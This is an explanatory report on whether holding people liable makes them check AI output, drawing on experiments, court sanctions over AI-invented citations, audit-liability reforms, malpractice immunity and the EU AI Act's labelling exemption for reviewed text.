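Economic models predict that people check AI output more carefully when they have to answer for its errors. The case against disclaimers depends on this prediction, because it assumes that disclaimers weaken this motive to check. So far, experiments support the prediction less clearly than the models suggest.

### Doctors who share responsibility with the AI's developers

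The closest test is a Chinese trial with 96 licensed physicians, reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026). Each physician was given ten written cases adapted from the national medical licensing exam. For each case, they made a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, they could change their own.

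Liu and Wu randomly divided the physicians into four groups of 24. One group read that they were fully responsible for the diagnosis, and another read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. A third group had "dynamic" responsibility, in which cues about responsibility appeared when a physician and the AI disagreed. The control group had none of these arrangements.

| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
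|---|---|---|
| Control group | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Shared equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Cues at disagreements with the AI | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling doctors they were fully responsible seems to have made no difference. But the control group were also doctors, who normally assume they are responsible for their own diagnoses, so the statement probably told the doctors who received it little they didn't already believe. With only 24 people in each group, the true effect could also be anywhere from nine percentage points worse to ten points better.

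The group that shared responsibility is more relevant to disclaimers because these physicians were relieved of some of their usual responsibility. Their diagnostic accuracy was about ten points lower than the control group's. If sharing responsibility made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time (P = .07), so the evidence is suggestive at best. Their confidence also matched their accuracy much less closely, and the statistical evidence for that difference is much stronger.

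The improvement in the group with cues is harder to attribute to chance (P = .004), and Liu and Wu had registered their planned analyses before collecting the data. But the improvement may have little to do with responsibility. A message that interrupts a physician just as she and the AI disagree could help by making her think again, whatever it says about blame. The trial would have needed a group that saw the same interruption without mention of responsibility to separate the two explanations.

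The trial also doesn't show that anyone checked more, because it recorded diagnoses and confidence but not whether physicians looked anything up. The group with cues changed their answers more often than the control group, and if GPT-5.2 was usually right, deferring to it would have raised their scores. Deference can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians who shared responsibility changed their answers about as often and did worst. The gap of 0.04 also looks almost too good, since luck alone would usually move a physician's score by more than that over ten cases.

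Physicians faced no consequences for getting a case wrong, so the trial tested only telling people they are responsible, which is much weaker than a real threat of a lawsuit.

### Pilots, students and recruiters

The idea that accountability might reduce automation bias comes from cockpit research in the 1990s. In one experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, students monitored a simulated flight with help from an automated aid. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that their gauges were always right. Six times, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, and the students followed it in an average of 3.92 of those cases. Checking took only a glance at another part of the screen, so the effort required can't explain why they didn't do it.

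Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested accountability as a remedy in 2000. People who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias in flight simulations, according to a summary by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*

In an earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, by contrast, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often, but the researchers found this only when they went back through the data. Cautious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Like the Chinese physicians, pilots also already feel strongly responsible before an experiment begins, so an experimenter can add less.

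That explanation doesn't work for the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, in which most of the 93 participants were students. They played recruiters who chose five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. For each of two jobs, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening pages with more detail. Software recorded every page they opened, so the experiment is one of the few that measured checking directly.

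One group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. They felt more responsible than the control group but may not have checked more. In the first task, they opened an average of 10.5 of the most detailed applicant pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance.

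A third group instead read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. They opened 15.2 of those pages, significantly more than the control group, although they didn't spend more time on the task overall. This warning did better than most of the general warnings tested on chatbot users, perhaps because it told people what to do and the information was one click away. Participants who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants.

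With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of responsibility. The students also had little at stake beyond some embarrassment if they had to explain a poor choice to a researcher.

Accountability can also make people work harder at the wrong thing. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) studied 40 people who each did a task alongside an AI partner. Those who expected to justify their strategy took longer over decisions and shared more resources with the AI. The AI's results improved, but their own got worse.

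Many psychologists generally expect better judgment from people who must answer for how they reached a decision than from people who answer only for how it turned out, because worrying about the result can make people defensive. The legal distinction between negligence and strict liability is roughly similar. If they are right, a deployer might check more thoughtfully under a negligence rule, although the results from the students who expected questions about their reasoning give this little support.

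### Money for right answers

Paying people for accuracy is closer to liability than telling them they are responsible, since a wrong answer then costs them something.

Money seems to change how people use AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice less often and answered more accurately when they had money at stake. The stakes didn't improve accuracy when no AI advice was available, so they probably made people more selective about using the AI rather than just making them try harder.

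But people who rely less on AI don't always do better. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses made participants less likely to accept the AI's suggestion without trying the problem themselves. The researchers had hoped for this on problems where people tended to beat the AI, but it also happened on problems where the AI was better. A bonus that rewarded effort on both kinds of problem made participants work more but didn't improve their results.

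*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found even less benefit. Its researchers paid raters for accuracy while an AI helped them judge answers, expecting to repeat a 2023 result in which higher pay had reduced over-reliance. The payments did not reduce over-reliance or significantly improve overall accuracy.

These mixed results make sense if people can't tell where the AI is wrong. In the earlier example of a chatbot whose mistakes were mostly about recently changed rules, checking the other 900 answers cost far more than it saved. A bigger penalty for errors would encourage readers to check more answers, but they still wouldn't know which ones to check.

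A trial at Clemson University could give a clearer answer about penalties. In *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) planned to have 400 people count objects in pictures for 25 cents per correct answer. A mistake costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group, and the AI's suggestions are right two thirds of the time. The researchers scheduled the experiment to end on 7 October 2026 and had posted no results as of their last registry update, in September.

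A participant who copies every suggestion still makes an average profit of about four cents per picture, even at the highest penalty. The trial can therefore show whether people check more as the penalty for errors rises, even when copying without checking remains profitable.

### When the AI sounds certain

An AI's confidence can also weaken the effect of responsibility on checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements were true. Each statement came with an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could win another $20 if their estimates were accurate.

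They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a 50% chance. Much of this was sensible, because the researchers had adjusted the AI's estimates so that about 90% of the statements it rated 90% likely were true. When a well-calibrated AI is confident, an error is less likely, so checking is less useful, as it was for the architect with a more accurate AI.

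In a second round with new participants, some statements came with the AI's estimate and some without. Seeing the estimate reduced effort by about a tenth, but accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. When the AI was confident, people would have been even more accurate if they had accepted its estimate, because they trusted their own judgment too much.

These participants answered with GPT-4o's help in 2024. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. For tasks like this one, making ordinary people responsible for checking could waste their time or even introduce mistakes.

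The result depends on two features that many real tasks lack. Chatbots usually state right and wrong answers with the same assurance, so readers who check less when an answer sounds certain also check less when it is false. The participants' checks were also often poor, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. A reliable check, such as looking up whether a court case exists, is much more valuable.

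### Lawyers who must answer for their filings

People who answer to clients often say that they check AI output before delivering it. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, interviewed 27 workers at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023. The workers described checking drafts against professional standards, looking for real sources when the AI's references failed, and doing some tasks without AI. These are self-reports, and the study had no comparison group of workers whose clients couldn't blame them.

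Lawyers' mistakes are better documented because they end up in published decisions. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court is responsible for it, whatever tools she used, and can't disclaim its citations. If responsibility reliably led to checking, lawyers would almost never cite cases that AI had invented.

The best-known counterexample is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to the judges whose names were on the invented opinions.

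*Mata* is one entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a worldwide database of court cases kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

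Of these, 1,492 were American. Vaquill counted 885 entries for people representing themselves and 587 for lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by mid-October.

Worldwide, however, growth may have stopped accelerating. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December. The database then grew by about five cases a day until mid-May, and at about the same rate from then until October. These rates are rough because Charlotin adds some decisions long after the courts issue them.

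### Why a rising count doesn't show that responsibility fails

The number of cases depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, how many of those they leave unchecked, how often the AI invents something and how often a court notices. Only the second factor shows whether holding lawyers responsible makes them check more. The hypothetical figures below show how the number of cases could rise tenfold even as lawyers became much more careful.

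| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that nobody checks | 20% | 5% |
| Unchecked filings with a fake citation (5%) | 100 | 250 |
| Share of those that a court notices | 10% | 40% |
| Cases in the database | 10 | 100 |

AI use has grown since *Mata*, and judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for fake citations. People without lawyers have also brought more federal cases, and filed more documents in them, since generative AI arrived, according to a March 2026 working paper by Shah and Levy summarised in the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina.

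Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers checked properly, because those filings never reach the database. So a drop in the database's count wouldn't prove that lawyers check more when they are held responsible. Better AI could lower the count even if lawyers checked nothing.

Comparing American lawyers with Americans who represent themselves is slightly more informative. People without lawyers are also responsible for their filings, but they have no licence to lose and courts seldom fine them. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found at least 24 who had faced monetary sanctions since mid-2023, the largest of more than $66,000. People without lawyers account for about 59% of the American entries, although lawyers probably file most court papers. This fits the idea that people with more to lose check more. But lawyers also have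 access to legal databases and know how to use them, so they can check more easily and better.

### What a lawyer saves by not checking

Some penalties have become severe. The largest against an American lawyer in Vaquill's count is $110,204, from orders in December 2025 and March 2026 in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court found that the lawyers' side had deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the legal claims those cases supposedly supported. It called this a coverup. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

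In October 2026, a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his fake citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already ended the case over those citations. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes a lawyer who had to pay more than $55,000 for the time opposing counsel spent on his fabrications. The court also referred him to the Alabama State Bar and recommended that the bar find him incompetent to practise. Awards like these come close to making lawyers pay for the harm they cause, because the money goes to the people whose time they wasted.

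Most penalties are much smaller. Vaquill found that 158 of the 587 American entries for lawyers included a dollar figure above $1, with a median of $3,000, and 116 included a professional sanction.

Fines alone give lawyers little reason to check citations, by a rough calculation. Suppose that looking up every citation in a brief takes an hour of a lawyer's time, worth $300, that one unchecked brief in 20 contains a fake citation, and that courts notice half of these. A lawyer who doesn't check then has a 2.5% chance of getting caught. If caught, she has about a 27% chance of a typical $3,000 penalty, going by Vaquill's count. Spending $300 of her time on checking therefore saves her an average of about $20 in fines.

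She would therefore spend $300 on checking only if she expected exposure to cost her more than $12,000 in total. It easily could, because the decision is public and usually names her, her client may leave, and the bar may investigate. A lawyer who cares about her reputation has a good reason to check, while one with few clients and little reputation left may not. The chances of a fake citation and of detection are guesses, but lawyers have to guess them too, and one who has never seen a colleague caught will probably guess too low.

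If software can confirm for $10 that every cited case exists, even the $20 in expected fines is enough to make that check worthwhile. Charlotin has built a reference checker of this kind, PelAIkan. But confirming that a case exists doesn't reveal whether a lawyer has described it correctly. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven misrepresented decisions as well as the invented ones.

Courts may also be penalising a smaller share of cases. Langham (2026) tallied Charlotin's American entries on 27 July for *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for the Maryland bar. Courts had imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 cases from 2025 (19%) but in only 58 of the 668 from 2026 (9%). Referrals to disciplinary authorities fell from 59 to 21. These figures suggest that a lawyer who gets caught is now less likely to be fined, although Langham sees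 an ongoing crackdown. Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to fines. A change in who gets caught doesn't explain the drop, since self-represented people make up about 60% of the cases in both years.

Judges often go easier on lawyers who admit a mistake quickly. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have fined her less if she had been more forthcoming. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two, at $3,000, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

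Leniency encourages lawyers to correct the record, and a fake citation does more damage the longer it stays there. But leniency also weakens the incentive to check in the first place. A local lawyer who expects to avoid a fine by apologising has less reason to insist on receiving the next filing a day earlier to check it.

### Orders to certify or disclose AI use

Since *Mata*, some judges have required lawyers to disclose whether they used AI or to certify that somebody checked the output. Disclosure alone works much like an AI label, because the judge learns which tool produced the text but not whether the cited cases exist. It may still lead her to look more closely, which makes her more likely to catch fake ones. Certification requires the lawyer to make a claim about the checking itself.

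Courts disagree about whether they need such rules. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring certificates throughout its circuit and decided against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed the requirement for two years, but only on the firm it had sanctioned. At least one state has changed its court rules so that filings must include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited," according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

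That wording has an advantage over rules that refer to AI, because lawyers may not think of their usual research software as AI, even though it can also invent cases. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up sources before answering. Newer versions may do better, but in an April 2026 case involving a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

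In theory, a certificate that a lawyer has checked every case adds little, because her signature already makes her responsible for the filing. It might remind her to check at the right moment, like the cues in Liu and Wu's trial. It also makes her harder to believe if she later says she didn't know she had to check. But if lawyers sign it with every filing, they may stop reading it.

There is no good evidence yet on whether judges' standing orders work. In a 2025 Stanford CIS review of 114 American cases involving lawyers, Riana Pfefferkorn points out that fake citations persist despite these orders. The orders don't stop every lawyer, but there might have been more fake citations without them. Judges may also issue orders because they have already seen the problem, so courts with orders could have more fake citations even if the orders help.

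Researchers could avoid this problem because many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, and only some judges require certificates. They could run citation-checking software over every filing in such a court, including the ones nobody questioned, and compare the rate of fake citations between the two groups of judges. Lawyers who appear before both kinds of judge might check all their filings, so the comparison would probably understate the effect of requiring certificates.

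## What happened in other fields when liability was lifted or a signature was required?

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether organisations check AI output less once they disclaim responsibility for it. But in several older fields, lawmakers have changed who pays for mistakes, often for some people and not others, so researchers could compare the two groups.

Auditing is the closest parallel to checking AI output, because companies pay auditors to verify accounts that somebody else prepared, and investors rely on the result. If auditors verified less when they faced less liability, AI disclaimers would look more worrying.

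### Protecting auditors' savings

Most British audit firms used to be ordinary partnerships, in which a lawsuit over one partner's careless audit could cost every partner their savings. Open claims against the six largest firms rose from 3 in 1983 to 627 in 1993. From 2001, firms could become limited liability partnerships (LLPs), which protect the personal wealth of partners who did nothing wrong.

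Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, give the example of a firm that owns $50 million and loses a $150 million lawsuit. In an ordinary partnership, the partners lose the $50 million and up to $100 million of their own money. In an LLP, the firm still loses its $50 million, but only the careless partner loses her savings as well.

In theory, limited liability could make audits better or worse. A partner in a limited liability partnership (LLP) has less reason to monitor her colleagues or pay for staff training. But she has more reason to be careful on her own audits, because her care now protects her savings. In an ordinary partnership, she could lose them through a colleague's mistake, however careful she was.

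Lennox and Li compared 38 firms that became LLPs with 57 that didn't, using almost 393,000 audits from 1999 to 2008. Nobody can directly observe how thorough an audit was, so they used indirect signs. One was how often auditors issued a modified opinion, which flags a problem such as doubt about whether the company will survive. Another was abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that hasn't yet arrived as cash, and unusually large ones can mean that managers are making profit look higher and the auditor is allowing it.

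Neither sign changed detectably after firms became LLPs. The firms' fees and client numbers didn't fall either, so clients apparently didn't think the audits had become less valuable.

The firms did take on riskier work. The share of their fees that came from publicly traded companies, whose investors are more likely to sue, rose by 2.7 percentage points, a large increase given that the share was about 6% just before they switched. A deployer with a disclaimer might likewise check each answer as carefully as before but start using AI for riskier questions, and that change would not show up in a study that measured only checking.

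The main weakness of this test is that the law may not have lifted enough liability. A partner who did a careless audit could still lose her savings, and the firm could still lose everything it owned, whereas an effective disclaimer would protect both. The firms also chose whether to switch. Lennox and Li compared each firm with its own past, which accounts for lasting differences between firms but not for other changes that happened at the same time as the switch.

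Incorporation protects an audit firm's careless partners as well as its careful ones. Lennox and Li cite research by Firth and colleagues on Chinese audits from 2000 to 2004, which found that partnerships with unlimited liability were more likely than incorporated firms to issue modified opinions. We would expect this if auditors become less demanding once their mistakes can't cost them their savings. But the two kinds of firm may have differed in other ways, and China had fewer other safeguards for audit quality.

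### Making a partner sign

Some reforms have added accountability instead. Britain has required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report in their own name for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the signature requirement took effect, and with companies in the United States and other European countries. Afterward, abnormal accruals fell, and companies became less likely to meet an earnings threshold, which managers sometimes reach by adjusting the figures. Auditors also qualified more reports and charged higher fees. One possible explanation for the higher fees, which Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* quotes from the paper, is that a more accountable partner may have her team do more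 work.

The timing makes these results hard to interpret. The rule applied to all British companies at about the same time, during the financial crisis, so they could only be compared with foreign companies, which the crisis may have affected differently. Auditors would probably have qualified more reports in a recession even without the rule. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, found that analysts had better information about British companies after the change, partly because of better audits. But that study used the same reform, so the crisis complicates its results too.

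The Netherlands also started to require signatures, but *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) detected no substantial change in audit quality. The study compared Dutch audits under the requirement with earlier ones and with audits in the UK, which did not introduce signatures at the same time.

### Naming the partner on a form

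In 2009, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, also suggested requiring audit partners to sign their own names. Audit firms objected, and partners still sign only the firm's name. Instead, for audit reports issued since 31 January 2017, the board has required the firm to name the partner on a separate form, which it can file up to 35 days after the report becomes public.

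Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, first compared the same companies before and after the rule requiring audit partners to be named. Abnormal accruals fell, as did a score that predicts misstated accounts, but auditors seemed to give more wrong opinions about companies' internal controls. Audit fees rose. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, also found higher fees in the first year, and concluded that audits had improved.

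Most of the apparent improvement disappeared when Cunningham and colleagues added comparison groups. One group consisted of companies that had already revealed the audit partner's name in recordings or transcripts of their annual meetings, so the rule changed little for them. Another consisted of companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule took effect. The rule made no significant difference on eight of the nine measures of audit quality. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner. Audit fees rose about 4% relative to the first group, but not significantly relative to the second.

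A result can also be insignificant because there is too little data, so the range of plausible effects matters. Relative to companies that had already revealed the name, the plausible change in abnormal accruals ranged from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014, as a share of the company's assets. Carcello and Li estimated a fall of 0.041 for Britain. The American rule may have had some effect, but almost certainly a much smaller one than they attributed to the British rule.

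Cunningham and colleagues studied only the first year, when investors had no database of each partner's past audits. They also couldn't count accounts that companies later had to correct, because errors typically take two or three years to come to light. Investors seem to have taken little notice at first. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) mentions early research that found no significant market reaction when the forms came out.

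### Why a signature may do more than a name

An audit partner signs the report when she decides that the accounts are good enough, and she can still order another check at that point. The firm can fill in the form that names her weeks later. Investors see a signature on the report itself but have to look up the form on the PCAOB's website. Steven Harris, a PCAOB board member, wanted partners to accept responsibility by signing, "as opposed to simply being identified in a newly developed form".

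Audit firms warned that a partner named in the audit report itself could face lawsuits under American securities law. They worried much less about naming the partner on the form, which suggests that the form added little liability. The form also gave no new information to the people who hire auditors. In the Federal Register (2016), the PCAOB acknowledged that a company's management and audit committee already knew who the partner was. The PCAOB expected the rule to work through partners' reputations with investors, and to affect some partners more than others.

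In *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality*, Blay, Gooden and colleagues (2019) tested disclosure and signature requirements in a laboratory market where participants played auditors who could misreport. Naming the participants reduced misreporting, and requiring them to sign as well reduced it further. The effects came from participants who were more sensitive to social norms.

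In a related experiment, *Can social norm activation improve audit quality?*, signing reduced misreporting only when the investor was another participant rather than a computer. An employee who approves a chatbot's answers for thousands of strangers may therefore feel less bound by her signature than one who writes to a client she knows.

These experiments measured honesty, and a participant who reports truthfully has not necessarily looked harder for errors. They also don't explain why Dutch audits stayed the same. Partners there may already have felt accountable, as American audit firms said of their own partners, who face inspections and lawsuits. A signature would then add little, just as telling physicians they were fully responsible made no detectable difference in Liu and Wu's trial.

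### Patients who couldn't sue

The US military removed far more liability than the British law on LLPs did. Active-duty service members could not sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their spouses and children could, as could anyone treated at a civilian hospital. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) points out that comparisons between patients who can and cannot sue are rare, because similar patients in the same system usually have the same right to sue.

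*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) also uses hospital closures on military bases. When a base hospital closes, more of the service members nearby go to civilian hospitals, where they gain the right to sue. Their families also move to civilian hospitals, but the families could already sue. If treatment changes more for service members than for their families, the right to sue is a likely reason, since both groups have moved to civilian doctors.

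Frakes and Gruber found that spending on hospital stays was 5% lower when patients couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the difference appeared to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study.

A diagnostic test is a kind of check, so this is some of the best evidence that people check less when nobody can sue them. It also suggests that many of the skipped checks weren't worth their cost, like the $90 check in the earlier example that prevented only $80 of harm.

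However, a study can fail to detect real harm. Most tests find nothing, so skipping some would hurt only a few patients, and a missed diagnosis can take years to show. Frakes and Gruber describe their evidence as suggestive. Military doctors also had other reasons to be careful, since they met their patients and answered to superiors. When a family member sued over care at a military hospital, the government paid the damages, so immunity saved the doctor less than it might seem.

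Liability doesn't always lead to more treatment. In another study of military hospitals by the same two economists, doctors performed about 4% more caesarean sections when they were immune from malpractice suits, according to MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* Gruber explained that doctors may do less if they fear being blamed for something they did rather than something they failed to do. A deployer that fears lawsuits might similarly make its chatbot refuse legal questions instead of paying someone to check the answers.

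### Drivers who pay for less of the harm

Research on car insurance suggests that lifting liability can lead to more deaths. Some American states adopted no-fault insurance in the 1970s. Under this system, each driver's own insurer pays for her injuries, whoever caused the crash, and she can sue the other driver only if her injuries are serious enough. Careless drivers therefore pay for less of the harm they do.

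In a 2004 paper, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared traffic deaths over nearly three decades in states that did and didn't adopt no-fault laws. They concluded that the laws had increased deaths by several percent. Even a small percentage increase would mean many more deaths, which could easily outweigh what no-fault insurance saves in legal costs.

Other researchers dispute the finding. David Loughran, an economist at the research organisation RAND, had found no such effect in 2001. Families could usually still sue over a fatal crash, so no-fault laws could have caused more deaths only by making people drive less carefully in general. States also chose whether to adopt no-fault insurance, and those that did may already have had different trends in road deaths.

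If Cohen and Dehejia are right, liability affects how carefully people drive even though careless drivers already risk dying in a crash. An AI deployer's wrong answers don't put it in physical danger, so liability should matter more to it.

The findings on soldiers and drivers are compatible. Both the doctors and the drivers seem to have taken less care when they had less to lose, but some of the doctors' precautions had done little good, while the drivers' had saved lives. For a deployer, the harm from a disclaimer similarly depends on which checks get dropped. Dropping a third review of a restaurant recommendation does readers almost no harm, but dropping the only review of a medicine dose could kill someone.

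### What disclosure does to the person who discloses

A disclaimer may also affect the conscience of the people who issue it. Psychologists have studied this in advisers with conflicts of interest, who gain if their clients make a particular choice.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. These estimators saw the jar briefly and from a distance, but received advice from someone who had examined it more closely. The estimators earned more for accurate estimates, and so did some of the advisers. The other advisers earned more the higher the estimate was.

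Advisers with this conflict of interest suggested higher values, and they suggested even higher ones when they knew the estimator would be told about the conflict. Estimators who were told discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their estimates were worse than those of people who had received biased advice without disclosure.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. One is moral licence, in which an adviser who has given fair warning feels freer to look after herself. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which she expects the client to discount her advice and inflates it to compensate. The experiment could not separate them because both predict higher numbers after disclosure.

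Moral licence could easily apply to AI. A manager who has told visitors to "always double-check" may feel she has done her duty and can cancel the review she had planned. Strategic exaggeration is less relevant, because a deployer gains nothing by adding errors to make up for its readers' caution. At most, the deployer might make the answers sound more certain.

Later experiments found that disclosure can also improve advice. In 2014, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest often did so when they would otherwise have to disclose it. In 2019, Sah found that disclosure reduced bias in settings, such as medicine, that reminded advisers to put their clients first.

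Outside the laboratory, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) studied a Massachusetts law that made drug companies disclose their payments to doctors. They compared doctors in the state's border counties with doctors just across the state line. After the law, the Massachusetts doctors wrote fewer prescriptions in all three classes of drugs studied. The companies made the disclosures, so the doctors may have been reacting to publicity rather than to the relief of having confessed.

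None of this research measured checking, and the coin experiment put strangers together for a single session with no reputation to protect. But the later results suggest that disclosure works better when the discloser can avoid needing to disclose. An adviser who turns down a payment has nothing to disclose, but a deployer that checks every answer usually gets no such reward, because the warning stays up anyway. Anthropic, for example, requires a warning from its business customers and makes no exception for those who check.

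### How close each case is to a deployer

The table ranks the cases by how closely they resemble a deployer deciding whether to check AI output.

| Case | What is similar | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| 1. British audit firms that became LLPs | Organisations verify information for outsiders and lose part of their liability. | Careless partners stayed exposed, and verification is the product that audit firms sell. |
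| 2. Military patients who couldn't sue | Patients lost the right to sue, and doctors seem to have ordered fewer tests. | Doctors meet their patients, and the government pays for lawsuits against military hospitals. |
| 3. Audit partners who must sign or be named | One person answers for the quality of a check. | The rules add accountability, and removing it might not have the opposite effect. |
| 4. Advisers who disclose a conflict | A notice tells the recipient to be careful. | The experiments measured bias, which can occur without any unnoticed error. |
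| 5. No-fault car insurance | People who cause harm pay for less of it. | Drivers risk their own lives, and other drivers can also take precautions. |

The most alarming results, on drivers and on the coin jar, come from the cases that least resemble a deployer's situation. In the two cases closest to it, lifting liability had modest effects at most, which is a reason to doubt that a disclaimer alone would make a careful organisation stop checking.

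But auditors and military doctors still had strong reasons to be careful. Auditors can lose their licences and clients, and doctors have professional standards and superiors who can discipline them. Some deployers, such as law firms, are in a similar position, but the operator of a free chatbot has no licence to lose, and few visitors will discover that an answer was wrong. The audit and hospital studies are therefore weak evidence of how much such an operator would check without liability.

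## Which laws waive the AI label for those who review the text?

The EU's AI Act lets publishers of AI text leave off the AI label if a person reviews the text and someone takes responsibility for it. California's exemption for medical messages requires only the review.

### The EU's two conditions

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. It also does not apply to uses that the law authorises to fight crime.

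Deepfakes (realistic AI images, audio or video that could pass for authentic) get no such exemption, so a newspaper has to label one even if its editors have checked it carefully. This makes sense because checking can make a text accurate, but a fake photograph is still fake after editors check it.

The article doesn't define review, but the European Commission does so in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (20 July 2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission wrote them partly for the national authorities that will enforce the Act.

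### Which texts the rule covers

Under the guidelines, a text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. Private correspondence and internal company pages don't count. "Public interest" includes politics, public services, health, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. A lifestyle website that compares diets for a particular disease is covered, and so is a listed company that posts reports for investors.

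The Commission also lists texts that need no label under this rule, reviewed or not:

- fantasy novels
- advertisements and product descriptions, unless they make claims about matters like health, safety or sustainability
- a consultant's advice to a client on how to comply with regulations
- a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see

The last two exclusions matter most here, because deployers often tell clients and chatbot users to check the output. If a European city ran a chatbot like New York's, a different part of Article 50 would require the chatbot to make clear that it was an AI system, even if the city checked the answers.

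### What counts as review

The Commission defines human review as the "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. Editorial control means a responsible editor or editorial body actually uses its power to approve, change or reject the text on its substance, which also includes checking facts and sources. Someone has to check the facts in both cases, so the choice between review and editorial control makes little difference.

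Correcting spelling or grammar isn't enough, nor is a quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the text, or an editorial policy by itself. Automated review doesn't count either, even if the software would catch more errors than a person. A publisher can use such software, but it also needs a human review. That requirement could be wasteful where people add almost nothing to the AI's accuracy, as in the true-or-false task that Agarwal and colleagues studied.

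The exemption also lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text. For example, if an AI tool shortens an approved article for the newspaper's app and drops an important qualification, the short version needs a label or another review.

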